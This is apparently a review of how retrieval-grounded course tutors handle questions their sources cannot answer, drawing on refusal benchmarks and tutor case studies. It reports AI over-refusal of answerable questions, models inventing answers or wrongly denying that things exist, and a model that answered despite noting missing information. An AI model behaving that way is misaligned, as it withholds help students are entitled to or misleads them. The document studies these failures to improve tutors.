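| 0.9 | No | 0.67 | Decline |
| 0.5 | No | 0.38 | Decline |

Lowering the cut-off to 0.6 would let the third answer through. That may be worthwhile in general question answering, where high-confidence answers are often right. But in a grounded tutor, it lets the model answer from its own knowledge when its confidence is high, and its confidence can be high for a common misreading of p-values.

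Among the questions the models answered, the combined rule raised the share of correct answers by up to 2–10% compared with confidence alone. Gemma 2 27B gained the most, more than 10%, on one dataset when it answered only the highest-scoring questions, but it gained nothing on another dataset. Joren and colleagues measured correctness, not groundedness, so these gains don't show how much the rule would help a tutor. A stricter version would require sufficient context for every answer and use confidence only to decline more questions, for example when the model has trouble interpreting a passage.

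Training a model to decline was less successful. Joren and colleagues replaced a fifth of the answers in a set of training examples with "I don't know" and fine-tuned a small Mistral model on them. On one dataset, the model declined at most 2.2% of questions after the training, down from 11.8% before.

### Testing refusal with deliberately damaged text

Joren and colleagues' cases were either sufficient or insufficient, but a passage can fail to support an answer for several reasons. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, started with questions that leading models could answer and used language models to introduce six kinds of defect. A statistics tutor could meet all of them:

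| Defect | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The passage describes two tests, then gives a formula for "this test" |
| Contradiction | One passage gives the cut-off as 0.05, another as 0.01 |
| Missing information | The passage refers to the cut-off but never gives it |
| False premise | The student asks why the book recommends a test that it advises against |
| Wrong level of detail | The student asks for the average result in a field, but the passages report only two studies |
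| Request for an opinion | The student asks which of two tests is more elegant |

Each defect came in three intensities. At low intensity, a careful reader could still work out the answer, so the model should give it. At medium and high intensity, the model should decline and choose the code that matches the defect. Four language models created the cases, and a case entered the test only if all four approved it. This produced 1,600 cases with a single document and 1,506 with ten passages each, some irrelevant. When an expert checked a sample of 180 from each set, 93.1% of the single-document cases and 88.3% of the others passed.

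Muhamed and colleagues tested more than 30 models. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest refusal accuracy with one document, 73.0%, but scored only 36.1% with several, where DeepSeek-R1 did best at 47.4%. These figures count a refusal as correct only if the model also identified the right defect, so they understate how often the models declined. With one document, the Claude models answered only about 11% of the questions they should have declined.

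The two errors moved in opposite directions across models, with a correlation of −0.78:

| Model, with one document | Over-refusals | Missed refusals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 4.3% |
| Claude models | 32–42% | About 11% |
| o4-mini | 17.8% | 21.5% |

GPT-4o missed few refusals largely because it declined so often. Its 62.8% doesn't mean that a tutor running on it would decline most ordinary questions, because the answerable questions in this test all had a deliberate low-intensity defect, and the prompt's list of refusal codes may have encouraged the model to decline.

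The results by type of defect are more encouraging for a tutor. When the needed information was missing, as it is for the Bayes factor question, models declined for the right reason in 76–98% of the single-document cases. Models also used the "missing information" code as a catch-all, which probably raised the score. When the text had the wrong level of detail, no model did better than 31.1%. A tutor doesn't need to refuse for every defect, though. If two passages give different cut-offs, for example, it can often help more by reporting both.

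Refusal accuracy depends on the model, but larger models aren't reliably better. Llama 3.1 70B's refusal accuracy was about three times that of the 8B version, which CourseChat runs. The Qwen 1.5 models stayed below 17% at every size.

The leading models in RefusalBench date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, but evidence from 2026 suggests that over-refusal has persisted. In Banerjee and colleagues' comparison of search with full papers, all five models declined some answerable questions even when given the full text, so passages missed by the search can't be the only cause.

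*HopRefusalBench* (2026) extends this kind of testing to ten newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on questions that take several steps. It separates refusals for the right reason from generic refusals, refusals for a wrong reason, and cases where the model gave up on an earlier step it could have completed. A tutor needs the same distinction. Suppose a student asks whether p = 0.03 is significant under the course's rule, and the passages define a p-value but omit the cut-off. The tutor should decline to answer, but if it says "Your book doesn't define p-values", it gives a wrong reason and misleads the student about the book.

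### A course assistant in Madrid

*Design and Evaluation of a RAG-Based Educational Assistant Grounded in Course Materials* (Borrás-Gené, 2026) tested refusal in a working assistant for a vocational course in network administration. According to the preprint (Borrás-Gené, 2026), the software uses embedding search and always sends the five highest-ranked passages to GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. It uses no minimum score and no separate check. The system prompt tells the model to answer only from the passages and to return a fixed message if they don't contain enough information.

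After a classroom trial, Borrás-Gené put 30 prepared questions to the assistant. It answered all 16 that the course material fully covered, and Borrás-Gené rated 13 of these answers fully correct and three partly correct. The assistant declined seven of the eight questions chosen because the material didn't cover them. That is a good result for an older model with a single instruction, but eight such questions and one rater are too few to give a reliable error rate.

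The missed refusal was on a question about OpenShift Routes. OpenShift is a platform for running applications across many computers, and a Route makes one of those applications reachable from outside. OpenShift builds on another system, Kubernetes, which the course material did cover. The search returned passages about Kubernetes, and the model used them to write an answer about Routes that the passages didn't support. The t-test question about degrees of freedom could go wrong in the same way.

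A minimum score might not have prevented this, because passages about Kubernetes are likely to be very similar to a question about OpenShift. A check for sufficient context has a better chance, since it would first look for a description of a Route. The software could also check whether the question's main technical term appears in any of the passages, which would catch a term the course never uses. A missing term should only trigger a closer check, not an automatic refusal, because a student may use a different name for something the book explains.

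In the classroom trial, 10 of 19 students also agreed that the assistant sometimes couldn't answer because it was restricted to the syllabus. The survey can't show how many of those refusals were correct and how many came from poor search results. In a blog post, *Cuando la IA solo puede estudiar tus apuntes* (2026), Borrás-Gené suggests adding approved supplementary material and, where necessary, outside sources, and always telling the student which source an answer comes from. Instructors can already read their students' questions and the assistant's replies, so they could use the refusals to decide what to add. If several students ask about Routes, adding a page on the subject would let the assistant answer them without loosening the restriction.

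## What weakens refusal: more passages, repeated search and longer reasoning

A developer might try to improve a tutor's answers by sending the model more passages, letting it search again when the first results seem inadequate, or switching to a model that reasons at length before replying. Any of these changes can make the tutor less likely to decline a question that the book doesn't answer. If a student asks about Bayes factors and the book doesn't cover them, a second search will return more pages on p-values and hypothesis tests, which gives the model more material for an unsupported answer.

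### How DeclineCraft tests refusal

In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) measured several of these effects with questions about the video game Minecraft, chosen because its wiki records when each page first appeared. Their software could search only the pages as they stood on 31 March 2025. Those pages answer 700 of the test questions. The other 300, such as how many armor points copper horse armor provides, require facts from pages that players created later.

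A language model wrote both kinds of question by the same method, so the wording wouldn't reveal which ones had no answer. A second model checked each question against the older pages. The researchers then read all the unanswerable questions and replaced 21 that made no sense in the game.

A model might still have learned the newer facts in training, so Thakur and colleagues also asked the 300 questions without search. GPT-OSS 120B did best, with 19.8% correct. Its published knowledge cutoff is June 2024, before any of the new pages existed, so its correct answers were probably guesses based on older game rules. Because the other models scored no higher, the test gave no sign that any of them had seen the new pages.

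For the copper armor question, the search returns passages about leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor. Models responded in three ways:

| Response | Label |
|---|---|
| The passages list only the other four kinds, and the model would need to know whether copper armor exists (Gemma 4 31B) | Correct refusal |
| Copper horse armor "is not a recognized item in the game", so it gives 0 points (Qwen3 32B, with reasoning) | Premise denial |
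| It gives 8 points (Llama 3.3 70B, without search) | Invention |

The right answer is 4 points. A premise denial tells the user, without evidence, that something doesn't exist. The statistics tutor would make this mistake if it told the student that Bayes factors don't exist. Thakur and colleagues count only the first kind of response as a correct refusal. A judge model labelled the responses, and it agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 96% of a sample of 70.

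The prompt was looser than a grounded tutor's because it let models use their own knowledge as well as the passages. It told them to decline if neither contained the answer.

### One search against several

The test covered 27 models, 13 of which can run with reasoning on or off, for a total of 40 configurations. Each configuration answered every question without search, with one search that returned five passages, and with repeated search. In repeated search, the model read the first five passages, judged whether they were enough, and could request up to two more rounds.

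| Average over 40 configurations | No search | One search | Repeated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions: correct refusal | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Unanswerable questions: premise denial | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Unanswerable questions: answered anyway | 50.5% | 29.8% | 36.1% |
| Accuracy on answerable questions | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

One search significantly raised the rate of correct refusals in 38 configurations and significantly lowered it in none. The share of answerable questions that models attempted also rose, from 90.6% to 97.3%. Allowing further searches significantly lowered correct refusals in 30 configurations and raised them in none, while accuracy rose by less than a point.

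A question about the Sulfur Cube, a creature added to the game after the cut-off, shows how this can happen. Without search, GPT-OSS 120B invented three variants of the creature. After one search, it correctly declined to answer. After further searches, it found the page on the Magma Cube, a different creature, claimed that the two were the same, and described the Magma Cube's sizes. A tutor that keeps searching for Bayes factors could similarly find a page about likelihood ratios, a related idea, and present its formula as the answer.

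Repeated search gives the model more passages, chosen by different queries, and also requires it to judge whether they suffice. Eleven models took an extra test with ten passages from a single search. Their average rate of correct refusals fell from 56.8% with five passages to 51.7% with ten and 44.9% with repeated search. More text therefore probably explains part of the drop, and may explain more than the ten-passage test suggests, since two extra rounds of search can bring the total to 15 passages.

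The model judged the passages before each extra search round but not after the last one, so the software went on to the ordinary answering prompt even if the final search had found nothing useful. A developer could add a check for sufficient context after the last round and have the code decline to answer if the passages fail it. Thakur and colleagues didn't test this, and it would probably cause some over-refusals.

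*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when varying the number of searches o4-mini could make from 0 to 19. The model's accuracy on answerable questions jumped with the first search and stopped improving after about seven, but it refused fewer and fewer unanswerable questions as the limit rose. A low limit therefore sacrifices little accuracy and saves money.

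### More passages and closer matches

Eight of the models in DeclineCraft ran with one, two, three, five and ten passages. Averaging their scores gives these results:

| Passages | Correct refusal | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.5% | 54.7% |
| 2 | 56.0% | 64.5% |
| 3 | 54.8% | 68.2% |
| 5 | 52.4% | 70.4% |
| 10 | 49.9% | 72.2% |

Going from one passage to three raised accuracy by 13.5 points and lowered correct refusal by 3.7, a tradeoff most developers would accept. Going from five to ten raised accuracy by only 1.8 points and lowered correct refusal by 2.5. The effect on refusal varied by model. Between five and ten passages, Qwen3.5 27B's correct refusal rate fell from 33.7% to 26.3%, while Qwen3 32B's rose from 53.0% to 56.7%.

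Better search also weakened refusal. Thakur and colleagues normally merged keyword and embedding search by rank. For 12 models, they also tried a reranker and had a language model rewrite each question into three short search queries. With both additions, average accuracy rose from 70.1% to 71.4%, but correct refusals fell from 54.7% to 49.8%. Correct refusals fell in all 12 models, though few of the individual drops were statistically significant. Keyword search alone raised correct refusals to 59.4% but lowered accuracy to about 66%.

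One plausible explanation is that better search finds passages that look more like an answer. If a student asks about Bayes factors and the search returns a page on sampling, the model can easily tell that the page doesn't help. A page that compares the evidence for two hypotheses is harder to dismiss, even if it doesn't answer the student's question.

The student's wording can have the same effect. Every question in the test began with a short story about what the player was doing, such as riding a horse across the plains. For 71.3% of the unanswerable questions, the search returned a passage that the question writer had used for the story and that had no information about the missing fact. When Thakur and colleagues removed the stories, correct refusals rose in all ten models they tested, from 50.9% to 57.4% on average. Students often describe their situation too: "I compared two groups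 of ten patients and got p = 0.03, so what's the Bayes factor?" Most of that question is about material the book does cover. An evaluator who tests refusal only with bare questions will therefore get results that are too favourable.

### A small model with course syllabuses

*A Locally Deployed RAG-Based Academic Advising System for Course Selection* (Li and Iwata, 2026) tests different numbers of passages in Syllabot, a chatbot that uses syllabuses to answer students' questions about 97 courses at a Japanese university. Syllabot runs on the university's side rather than through an outside service, and uses RakutenAI-7B, a small model from 2024. It is supposed to answer only from the passages it receives.

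GPT-5.5 wrote 100 test questions, 25 of which had no answer in any syllabus. As Li and Iwata supplied more passages, Syllabot generally declined fewer of those 25. The size of the drop depended on whether the software used keyword search, embedding search or both. Answers to the other questions also became less grounded once the model received more than ten passages.

The model was able to decline, since it declined 70 of the 75 answerable questions when it had no syllabus text. Li and Iwata suggest that passages that seemed related to an unanswerable question made a plausible answer more likely. There were only 25 unanswerable questions, so each one changes the rate by four percentage points, and the size of the effect is uncertain. But the direction matches the average result for the newer models in DeclineCraft, and a school that runs a small model on its own computers, as CourseChat does,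 should be cautious about sending it ten or more passages.

### Newer and larger models

Among the 20 open models in DeclineCraft, larger ones answered more accurately, but size had no significant relationship with correct refusal. For example, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 27B are similar in size and were released two months apart in 2026. With one search and no reasoning, Gemma correctly refused 83.3% of the unanswerable questions and Qwen 36.0%, although Qwen was more accurate on the answerable ones. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) likewise found almost no difference in average refusal between the 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

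Release date had no significant relationship with correct refusal either, but that result depends on whether the evaluator counts premise denials as refusals. If they count, newer models do better, because they more often tell the user that the subject of the question doesn't exist. With one search, only the Qwen3.5 and Qwen3-Next families denied the premise more often than they admitted a gap. An evaluator who counts both responses as refusals could pick a model that regularly tells students, wrongly, that something doesn't exist.

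### Stricter prompts and training to refuse

Thakur and colleagues also tried the RefusalBench prompt, which tells the model to answer only from the supplied text. They ran six open models in nine configurations on 243 unanswerable and 299 answerable questions, each with only the top-ranked passage. The models declined 93–99% of the unanswerable questions, but 33–78% of the answerable ones. With the looser prompt, they declined only 5–19% of the answerable questions.

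These over-refusal figures include many questions that a grounded tutor should have declined. The one passage it received was the source of the answer only 46% of the time. A model that followed the strict prompt perfectly would have declined about half of the answerable questions, or somewhat fewer if other passages sometimes contained the answer. A configuration that declined only 33% probably answered some questions from its own knowledge.

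The strict prompt therefore prevented missed refusals well, and poor search caused much of the downside. Five passages would have helped, since they usually included the right one, but Thakur and colleagues didn't combine them with the strict prompt. Syllabot's results suggest that a small model may also follow such a prompt less well as the text gets longer.

Training a model to decline had a larger drawback. Trust-Align 3B is a version of Qwen2.5-3B that its developers trained to answer only from retrieved documents. With one search, its correct refusal rate was 89.3%, compared with 35.7% for the original model, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. Poor search can't explain most of these refusals, because the search missed the right passage for only about 63 of the 700 answerable questions, while Trust-Align declined 395.

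Changing the prompt achieved much of the same gain. The original Qwen2.5-3B, given a prompt template from Abstain-R1 (another model trained to decline), correctly refused 75.7% of unanswerable questions and still attempted 75.9% of answerable ones. Developers should try changing the prompt first, because that is easier than changing the model's training.

### Longer reasoning

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before the final answer. This helps with mathematics, but Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason reduced correct refusals by 24% on average. They gathered more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets and compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B.

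The loss extended to mathematics and science, the subjects developers mainly train reasoning models on. Some of these questions were ordinary word problems from which Kirichenko and colleagues had deleted everything before the final question. The models often made up the missing details and solved the resulting problem. Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy, but its refusals stayed level or got worse.

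These comparisons involve only two pairs of models, both derived from models released in 2024. DeclineCraft is a newer and cleaner comparison because it switches reasoning on and off in the same 13 models. Without search, reasoning significantly lowered correct refusals in eight models and raised them in none. The average loss was 14 points. With one search, the average change was under one point, because the six Qwen3 models gained an average of 11.6 points and the other seven lost an average of 11.6. Qwen3 8B rose from 35.0% to 63.4%, while Gemma 4 31B fell from 83.3% to 65.0%.

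The models also made different mistakes in the two studies. Kirichenko and colleagues describe models that filled gaps with invented details. In DeclineCraft without search, just over half of the refusals lost to reasoning became premise denials, in which the model said "this item doesn't exist" instead of "I don't know this item". Such a denial still leaves the user without an answer, but adds a claim the model can't support. If these denials counted as refusals, the average loss would disappear.

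A model may notice that a question lacks necessary information and answer anyway. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) gives the example of a problem about the price of a 36-minute payphone call. The rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the problem never states the initial rate. Qwen3-4B's reasoning explicitly identified what was missing in nearly four out of five of 404 unanswerable questions. In 42.7% of those cases, the model still gave an unsupported answer.

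Li and Gu blame training that rewards a model for reaching a final answer. Kirichenko and colleagues have some evidence for this from Tülu 3, a model whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. The earlier stages mostly improved refusal, but refusal got worse after the stage that rewarded answers that could be checked and were correct.

A short instruction recovers much of the loss. Li and Gu told Qwen3-4B to answer if the given information was enough and to abstain if it wasn't. Correct refusals rose from 47.0% to 74.8%, while its score on answerable questions only slipped from 90.6% to 90.3%. They then trained the model on the payphone problem alone, guided by its own responses under that instruction. This raised correct refusals to 86.1% without any instruction, but lowered its score on answerable questions by 3.5 points.

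A developer could also have software search the model's reasoning for signs of missing information before showing the answer. This would catch cases like the payphone problem but also cause false alarms. When Kirichenko and colleagues also gave their judge model the reasoning, it counted more answers to answerable questions as refusals, especially for s1.1, whose reasoning often includes doubts about its own work.

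More reasoning may not be worth the expense. Xie and colleagues ran o4-mini with search at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Between low and high effort, accuracy rose from 74.1% to 74.6%, correct refusals fell from 46.6% to 45.4%, and the cost per correct response nearly tripled. For a tutor that mostly looks up definitions, low effort is a sensible starting point, provided the developer tests it on the course's harder questions.

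### Why studies disagree about retrieval

In DeclineCraft, one search more than tripled the rate of correct refusals. Xie and colleagues found that search lowered it, from 54.7% to 47.7% on average over nine models. Much of their drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B. Without it, the average fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%. That is still very different from a rise of 39 points, and the main reason is probably the design of the studies:

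| Study | What the unanswerable questions ask | May the model use its own knowledge? | Effect on correct refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thakur and colleagues | Facts newer than the text and the training | Yes | One search raised it |
| Xie and colleagues | Things nobody knows, false premises, ambiguous questions | Yes | Search lowered it slightly in most models |
| Li and Iwata | Matters outside the syllabuses | No | More passages lowered it |

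The studies differ most in their questions. Xie and colleagues asked who won the 2030 World Cup, how many eggs tigers lay and what the capital of Georgia is, without specifying the country or the US state. A model can detect the problem in each of these without retrieved text, and a search mostly adds distractions, such as a page that names Tbilisi as the capital of Georgia. The copper armor question looks normal, so a model without search tends to guess. Passages that list four other kinds of armor give it grounds to refuse.

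The prompts differ too. Thakur and colleagues gave every model a sentence to use when declining. Xie and colleagues' standard prompt emphasized refusal less. When they told six models that declining was acceptable, correct refusals rose from 50.2% to 60.2%, while accuracy fell by 1.5 points. The 10-point gain in correct refusals is larger than the average loss they attribute to search.

Refusal also depends on what the passages say. When everything the search returned suggested that there was no answer, the models in Xie and colleagues' test declined about 90% of the time or more. When the passages only seemed to support an answer, they declined less than 20% of the time. Textbooks seldom state what they leave out, and adding a page that lists the missing topics may help only a little. When Xie and colleagues added ten documents per question that signalled the lack of an answer, refusals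 rose by only 3.6 points. They suspect that the search often ranked these documents too low. A short list of excluded topics in the system prompt would avoid that problem, because the model would see it with every question.

DeclineCraft would have accepted a correct answer from a model's training, but a grounded tutor's first rule forbids using outside knowledge. The models could at best guess the answers to DeclineCraft's unanswerable questions, so its results don't show how ten passages or a third search would affect refusal when the model already knows the answer. A developer can test this by choosing topics that the book omits but the model can explain, and asking about them with each search setting.

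## What to say when the text falls short

When a tutor replies "I can't answer that", the student doesn't learn why, and her next step depends on the reason. If the search missed a page, she should rephrase the question. If the book leaves the topic out, she should ask her teacher. If the teacher wants students to work out the answer themselves, rephrasing won't help. The table gives a good and a bad reply for six such situations.

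| Situation | Question | Good reply | Bad reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the page | "Could my result just be a fluke?" | "I didn't find this in the passages I searched. Which test did you run, and what did it report? That will help me search again." | "Your textbook doesn't cover this." |
| The book is silent | "What is a Bayes factor?" | "I searched the whole book for 'Bayes factor' and found no mention of it. Your teacher can tell you whether you need it." | "A Bayes factor measures how extreme a result is (p. 212)." |
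| The book answers in part | "Is p = 0.03 significant in this course?" | "Page 212 explains what 0.03 means, but I didn't find your course's cut-off. The result is significant if the cut-off is 0.05, but not if it is 0.01." | "Yes, it's significant." |
| The question misstates the book | "Why does page 212 define a p-value as the chance that the null hypothesis is true?" | "Page 212 defines it as the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. That isn't the chance that the hypothesis is true." | "Because a small p-value makes the null hypothesis unlikely." |
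| The question is outside the course | "Can you check my chemistry report?" | "I can't help with chemistry here. This tutor is only for the statistics course." | "I don't know any chemistry. What would you like to know about p-values?" |
| The teacher has reserved the answer | "What's the answer to homework question 4?" | "Your teacher has asked me not to give answers to this homework before the deadline. Page 212 has the definition you need. How does it apply to the result in the question?" | "The book doesn't help with that." |

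The last two bad replies are false as well as unhelpful. Any leading model can answer plenty of chemistry questions, and page 212 does help with the homework. A student who later finds the definition there has reason to ignore the tutor's next refusal, even if that refusal is correct.

A system can refuse a whole question when it could have answered part of it. Wen and colleagues treat refusal as a scale from 0 (a full answer) to 1 (a full refusal). They combine scores for how answerable the question is, how confident the model is in its reply, and how well the question and reply fit human values. If any of these scores is 0, the system declines completely. A tutor that scored the question about significance as a whole might count it as unanswerable because the text gives no cut-off, and withhold the definition too. Scoring each part separately would let it explain 0.03 and decline only to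 name the cut-off.

### Working out which situation applies

The model can't reliably work this out from the passages. If the search misses page 212, the model receives much the same input as if the book had no such page. But the software can compare the question with a list of open assignments before searching. If the question names a page, the software can also fetch that page so the model can check what the student says about it.

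If the passages don't contain enough to answer the question, the software can search the full text for the question's main term. If the term appears, the software checks that those pages give enough context before the model tries again. If the term doesn't appear, the tutor can say so, as in the reply about Bayes factors. The book might still use another name for the idea, so the tutor should tell the student which words the software searched for.

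### "I didn't find it" or "the book doesn't cover it"

"I didn't find this in the passages I searched" describes only the search, so it is true whether the search missed the answer or the book doesn't contain it. The model may have seen only five passages, which isn't enough to support a claim about the whole book, such as "The book doesn't cover this."

Suppose students ask 1,000 questions and the book answers 900 of them. If the search misses the right page for 9% of those 900, as it did in DeclineCraft, the tutor lacks the answer to 81 questions that the book covers and 100 that it doesn't. If the tutor declined all 181 with "the book doesn't cover this", that reply would be wrong for 45% of them. If students kept closer to the course, so that the book answered 950 of their questions, the share of wrong replies would rise to 63%.

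If the tutor says only that its search found nothing, the student can still try the index. But a student who asks about Bayes factors may spend ten minutes rephrasing a question that the book doesn't answer. With a full-text search, the tutor can make a stronger statement, and with a teacher's list of omitted topics, it can say outright that the book doesn't cover something.

### Correcting a student who may be right

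Denying the premise of a student's question can do more harm than declining to answer it. Suppose the book uses a cut-off of 0.05 in most chapters and 0.01 in the chapter on genetics. A student asks why the genetics chapter uses 0.01, but the search returns only an early page that gives 0.05. If the tutor replies, "Your book uses 0.05, not 0.01," and cites that page, it talks her out of a correct belief that a refusal would have left intact.

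Wen and colleagues count refuting the question as one of five ways a model can abstain, along with replies such as "I can't help" and "I don't know". A tutor needs more evidence to refute a question than to give the other replies. It should contradict a student's account of the book only if it has the page she is talking about. In the table, it can correct her about page 212 because the software fetched that page. For the genetics question, a safe reply would be, "The passage I found gives 0.05, but it isn't from the genetics chapter, so I can't confirm which cut-off that chapter uses." The same page number may lead to different text in the student's edition, so the tutor should say which edition it searched.

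### What AI companies expect of restricted assistants

AI companies let developers narrow what an assistant will do. In its *Model Spec*, OpenAI (2025) gives developers "broad latitude" and trusts that those who restrict users too much will lose out to competitors. Competition is a weak safeguard for students using a course tutor because their teacher chooses it, although many can open ChatGPT instead.

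The examples in the *Model Spec* vary in how openly the assistant declines. A shop's assistant, asked to sell a competitor's product, replies "No" and offers to describe its own. A recipe app's assistant, asked for sports news, replies that its expertise is cooking and offers to find a recipe, but doesn't say that it won't give the news. A mathematics tutor that may give only hints replies "Let's solve it step by step together", without mentioning that it isn't allowed to give the full solution. Wen and colleagues wouldn't count a reply that ignores or reframes the question as abstention. The shop assistant's reply is the best model for a tutor, because the student knows at once that she has to look elsewhere.

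OpenAI tells its models to be explicit when an instruction is beyond their abilities, but generally to ignore a user's request that conflicts with the developer's instructions. A tutor that follows these rules would admit that it can't read a scanned diagram, but might change the subject when a student asks for a homework answer that the developer has told it not to give. A developer who wants the tutor to be open about both limits should say so in the system prompt.

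For ChatGPT and its other consumer products, OpenAI also commits to making safety-critical information easy to access and to being open about the important rules behind a model's behavior. It encourages, but doesn't require, developers to do the same. A school that restricts a chemistry tutor to lecture notes therefore has to write its own exception, so that a student who asks about a spill gets safety advice even if the notes omit it.

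OpenAI lists admitting uncertainty as one way to limit the harm from a model's mistakes. But if a request is unclear, its default is for the model to give a robust answer or a safe guess, state any assumptions and ask a question where appropriate. That suits the question about a fluke, since the tutor could state what it takes "fluke" to mean and search again. It works less well when the text gives no cut-off, because 0.05 would look like a safe guess.

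These rules come from the October 2025 version. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both changes are relevant to a tutor's refusals, so developers should check the current wording before copying the older examples.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, including how they should balance helpfulness to Anthropic, the operators who build on its models and the end users. Operators sometimes don't make clear what they want. *Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution*, a commentary on the document, considers an assistant that gets general coding questions its operator hasn't ruled out. The commentator would mostly help, with some unease. OpenAI's recipe assistant, in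 contrast, declines to give sports news even though its prompt doesn't forbid other topics. The instruction "You are a statistics tutor" could therefore lead one model to check a chemistry report and another to decline.

The commentary advises operators to state whether they want help with unrelated tasks and to explain the reason for a restriction. For the statistics tutor, the system prompt might read: *Help only with this statistics course, because the other courses have their own rules about AI. If a question is outside the course, tell the student plainly that you can't help with it here.*

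### PeteChat's hints and warnings

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Tutor, Not Solver*, describe PeteChat, a tutor for Python programming courses at Purdue University. It runs on a model from the Llama 3 family and searches course materials. In early trials, the model sometimes invented references or confidently stated incorrect facts. The team changed the prompt so that the model would cite course material where possible, and otherwise reply "I'm not sure" or suggest where to look. They report fewer blatantly incorrect answers afterwards but give no figures.

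In fall 2025, before adding their main restrictions, they logged 284 messages from 31 conversations, half from students and half from the chatbot. Students asked outright for an answer in 7.0% of their messages and probed the chatbot's limits in 13.4% (22.0% when they were debugging homework). The chatbot gave a direct solution in six of its 142 messages and outdated or incorrect course information in two. The error rate among answers about deadlines and policies could be much higher than two in 142, because many of the chatbot's messages were hints or study plans, which seldom involve a deadline.

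Li and colleagues also interviewed two teaching assistants, an interface designer and a developer from their own team. The teaching assistants wanted the chatbot to give hints instead of homework solutions. They also wanted a warning on answers about course logistics, partly so that students wouldn't blame instructors for outdated information.

In the redesign, PeteChat declines to give a full solution when a question resembles part of an open assignment. Instead, it gives step-by-step hints and a reminder of the academic integrity rules. If the student persists, it offers to explain the underlying concepts or refers her to office hours. Instructors mark which uploads are assignments, and the software checks the submission dates, so the restriction can end when the assignment closes.

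A resemblance test can also flag innocent questions. If the statistics homework asks students to define a p-value, "What is a p-value?" looks like an attempt to get the answer, but the student may just need help with page 212. Explaining the concept straight away would avoid this problem in most cases. Hints help only if students use them. In the fall 2025 logs, 49 of the chatbot's messages led with a hint, but the researchers found no student message that built on one. They may have missed some because they usually gave each message a single label. Still, the result is a reason to test whether students follow hints before relying on them.

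For logistics questions, PeteChat retrieves a passage from the syllabus or announcements, shows when staff last updated the source, and asks students to check the course website. The update time is useful but can mislead, because staff may correct the reading list in a syllabus and leave an old exam date in the same file. A standard warning is also easy to ignore. One teaching assistant complained that students skip instructions because they "are not reading anymore". A direct link to the current announcement would probably work better, because students could check the date with one click.

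Li and colleagues haven't reported how well the redesigned PeteChat works or whether students learn more with it. Their interviews and logs explain the design but don't show that it succeeds.

### Offering outside knowledge or stopping

Developers disagree about what a tutor should do after it admits that the text falls short. Jill Watson and BLADE are strictly prompted to stop there. This keeps answers consistent with the course and avoids relying on students to notice a label such as "Not from your textbook". Many would probably miss it, judging by the teaching assistant's complaint about students who don't read.

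Borrás-Gené would let the Madrid assistant use outside sources, as long as it identifies them. A student who gets only a refusal may ask a general chatbot instead, which probably won't tell her how its answer differs from the book. OpenAI's default is similar, in that its models should refuse only if their instructions require it.

Much of the disagreement goes away if the rule depends on the situation. When the search has missed a page, an answer from outside knowledge replaces the book's explanation, perhaps with different notation, and the label "Not from your textbook" wrongly implies that the book has none. When the course's cut-off is missing, the model can't supply it from its training, because each course sets its own. When the teacher has reserved an answer, labelling it doesn't help, because the student still gets it.

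Labelled outside knowledge is most useful when a full search finds no mention of the topic. The tutor could then reply, "I found no mention of Bayes factors in your textbook, so this explanation comes from outside it. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data." The student gets a starting point and knows it isn't in her reading. A teacher who worries that students will mistake this material for course content can turn off outside knowledge. To decide, the teacher could ask students afterwards which parts of an answer came from the book, and how often they turned to another chatbot after a refusal.

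## Keeping the rules through a conversation

Students rarely stop at one question. After the tutor explains p = 0.03, a student may type "Why?", object that her notes give a different definition, or ask for the answer to the next exercise. The model still has to follow the system prompt, though its input now contains its own earlier replies as well as page 212.

### Turning "why?" into a searchable question

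Before searching, the software has to work out what "Why?" refers to. Usually, a language model rewrites the student's message as a question that makes sense alone, such as "Why does a p-value calculation assume that the null hypothesis is true?" *MTRAG* (2025), a test of search-based chatbots in conversation, includes a prompt for this, with instructions to stay close to the user's wording, add no terms that haven't come up in the conversation, and leave a clear question unchanged.

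In *MTRAG-UN*, Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of rewriting questions to stand alone, using 468 questions from conversations written by people. Of these, 214 made no sense without the earlier turns. For those 214, rewriting raised the share of relevant passages found in the top five results from 39% to 52% with the best of four search methods. For questions that already stood alone, the share rose from 40% to 46%.

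Rewriting can also build an earlier mistake into the question. Suppose the tutor has wrongly told the student that p = 0.03 means a 3% chance that the null hypothesis is true, and she asks "Why?" An accurate rewrite would be "Why does p = 0.03 mean a 3% chance that the null hypothesis is true?" Searching with that question should still find page 212, but the model shouldn't answer it as written because it assumes the mistake is true. CourseChat uses the resolved topic only for searching and gives the answering model the student's own words.

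Sometimes a question has no single right rewrite. If the tutor has just mentioned both a p-value and the 0.05 cut-off, "Why is it so small?" could refer to either. The tutor should ask which one the student means, but Rosenthal and colleagues found that models handled unclear questions poorly because they tended to pick one plausible reading and answer it.

### Earlier answers mistaken for sources

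A model can treat its own earlier replies as evidence. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from real chat logs. A user asked for code that used one method of data analysis, then asked for a different method. The model copied a setting from the old code into the new code, where it caused a bug. When the researchers removed the earlier reply from the input, the model wrote correct code.

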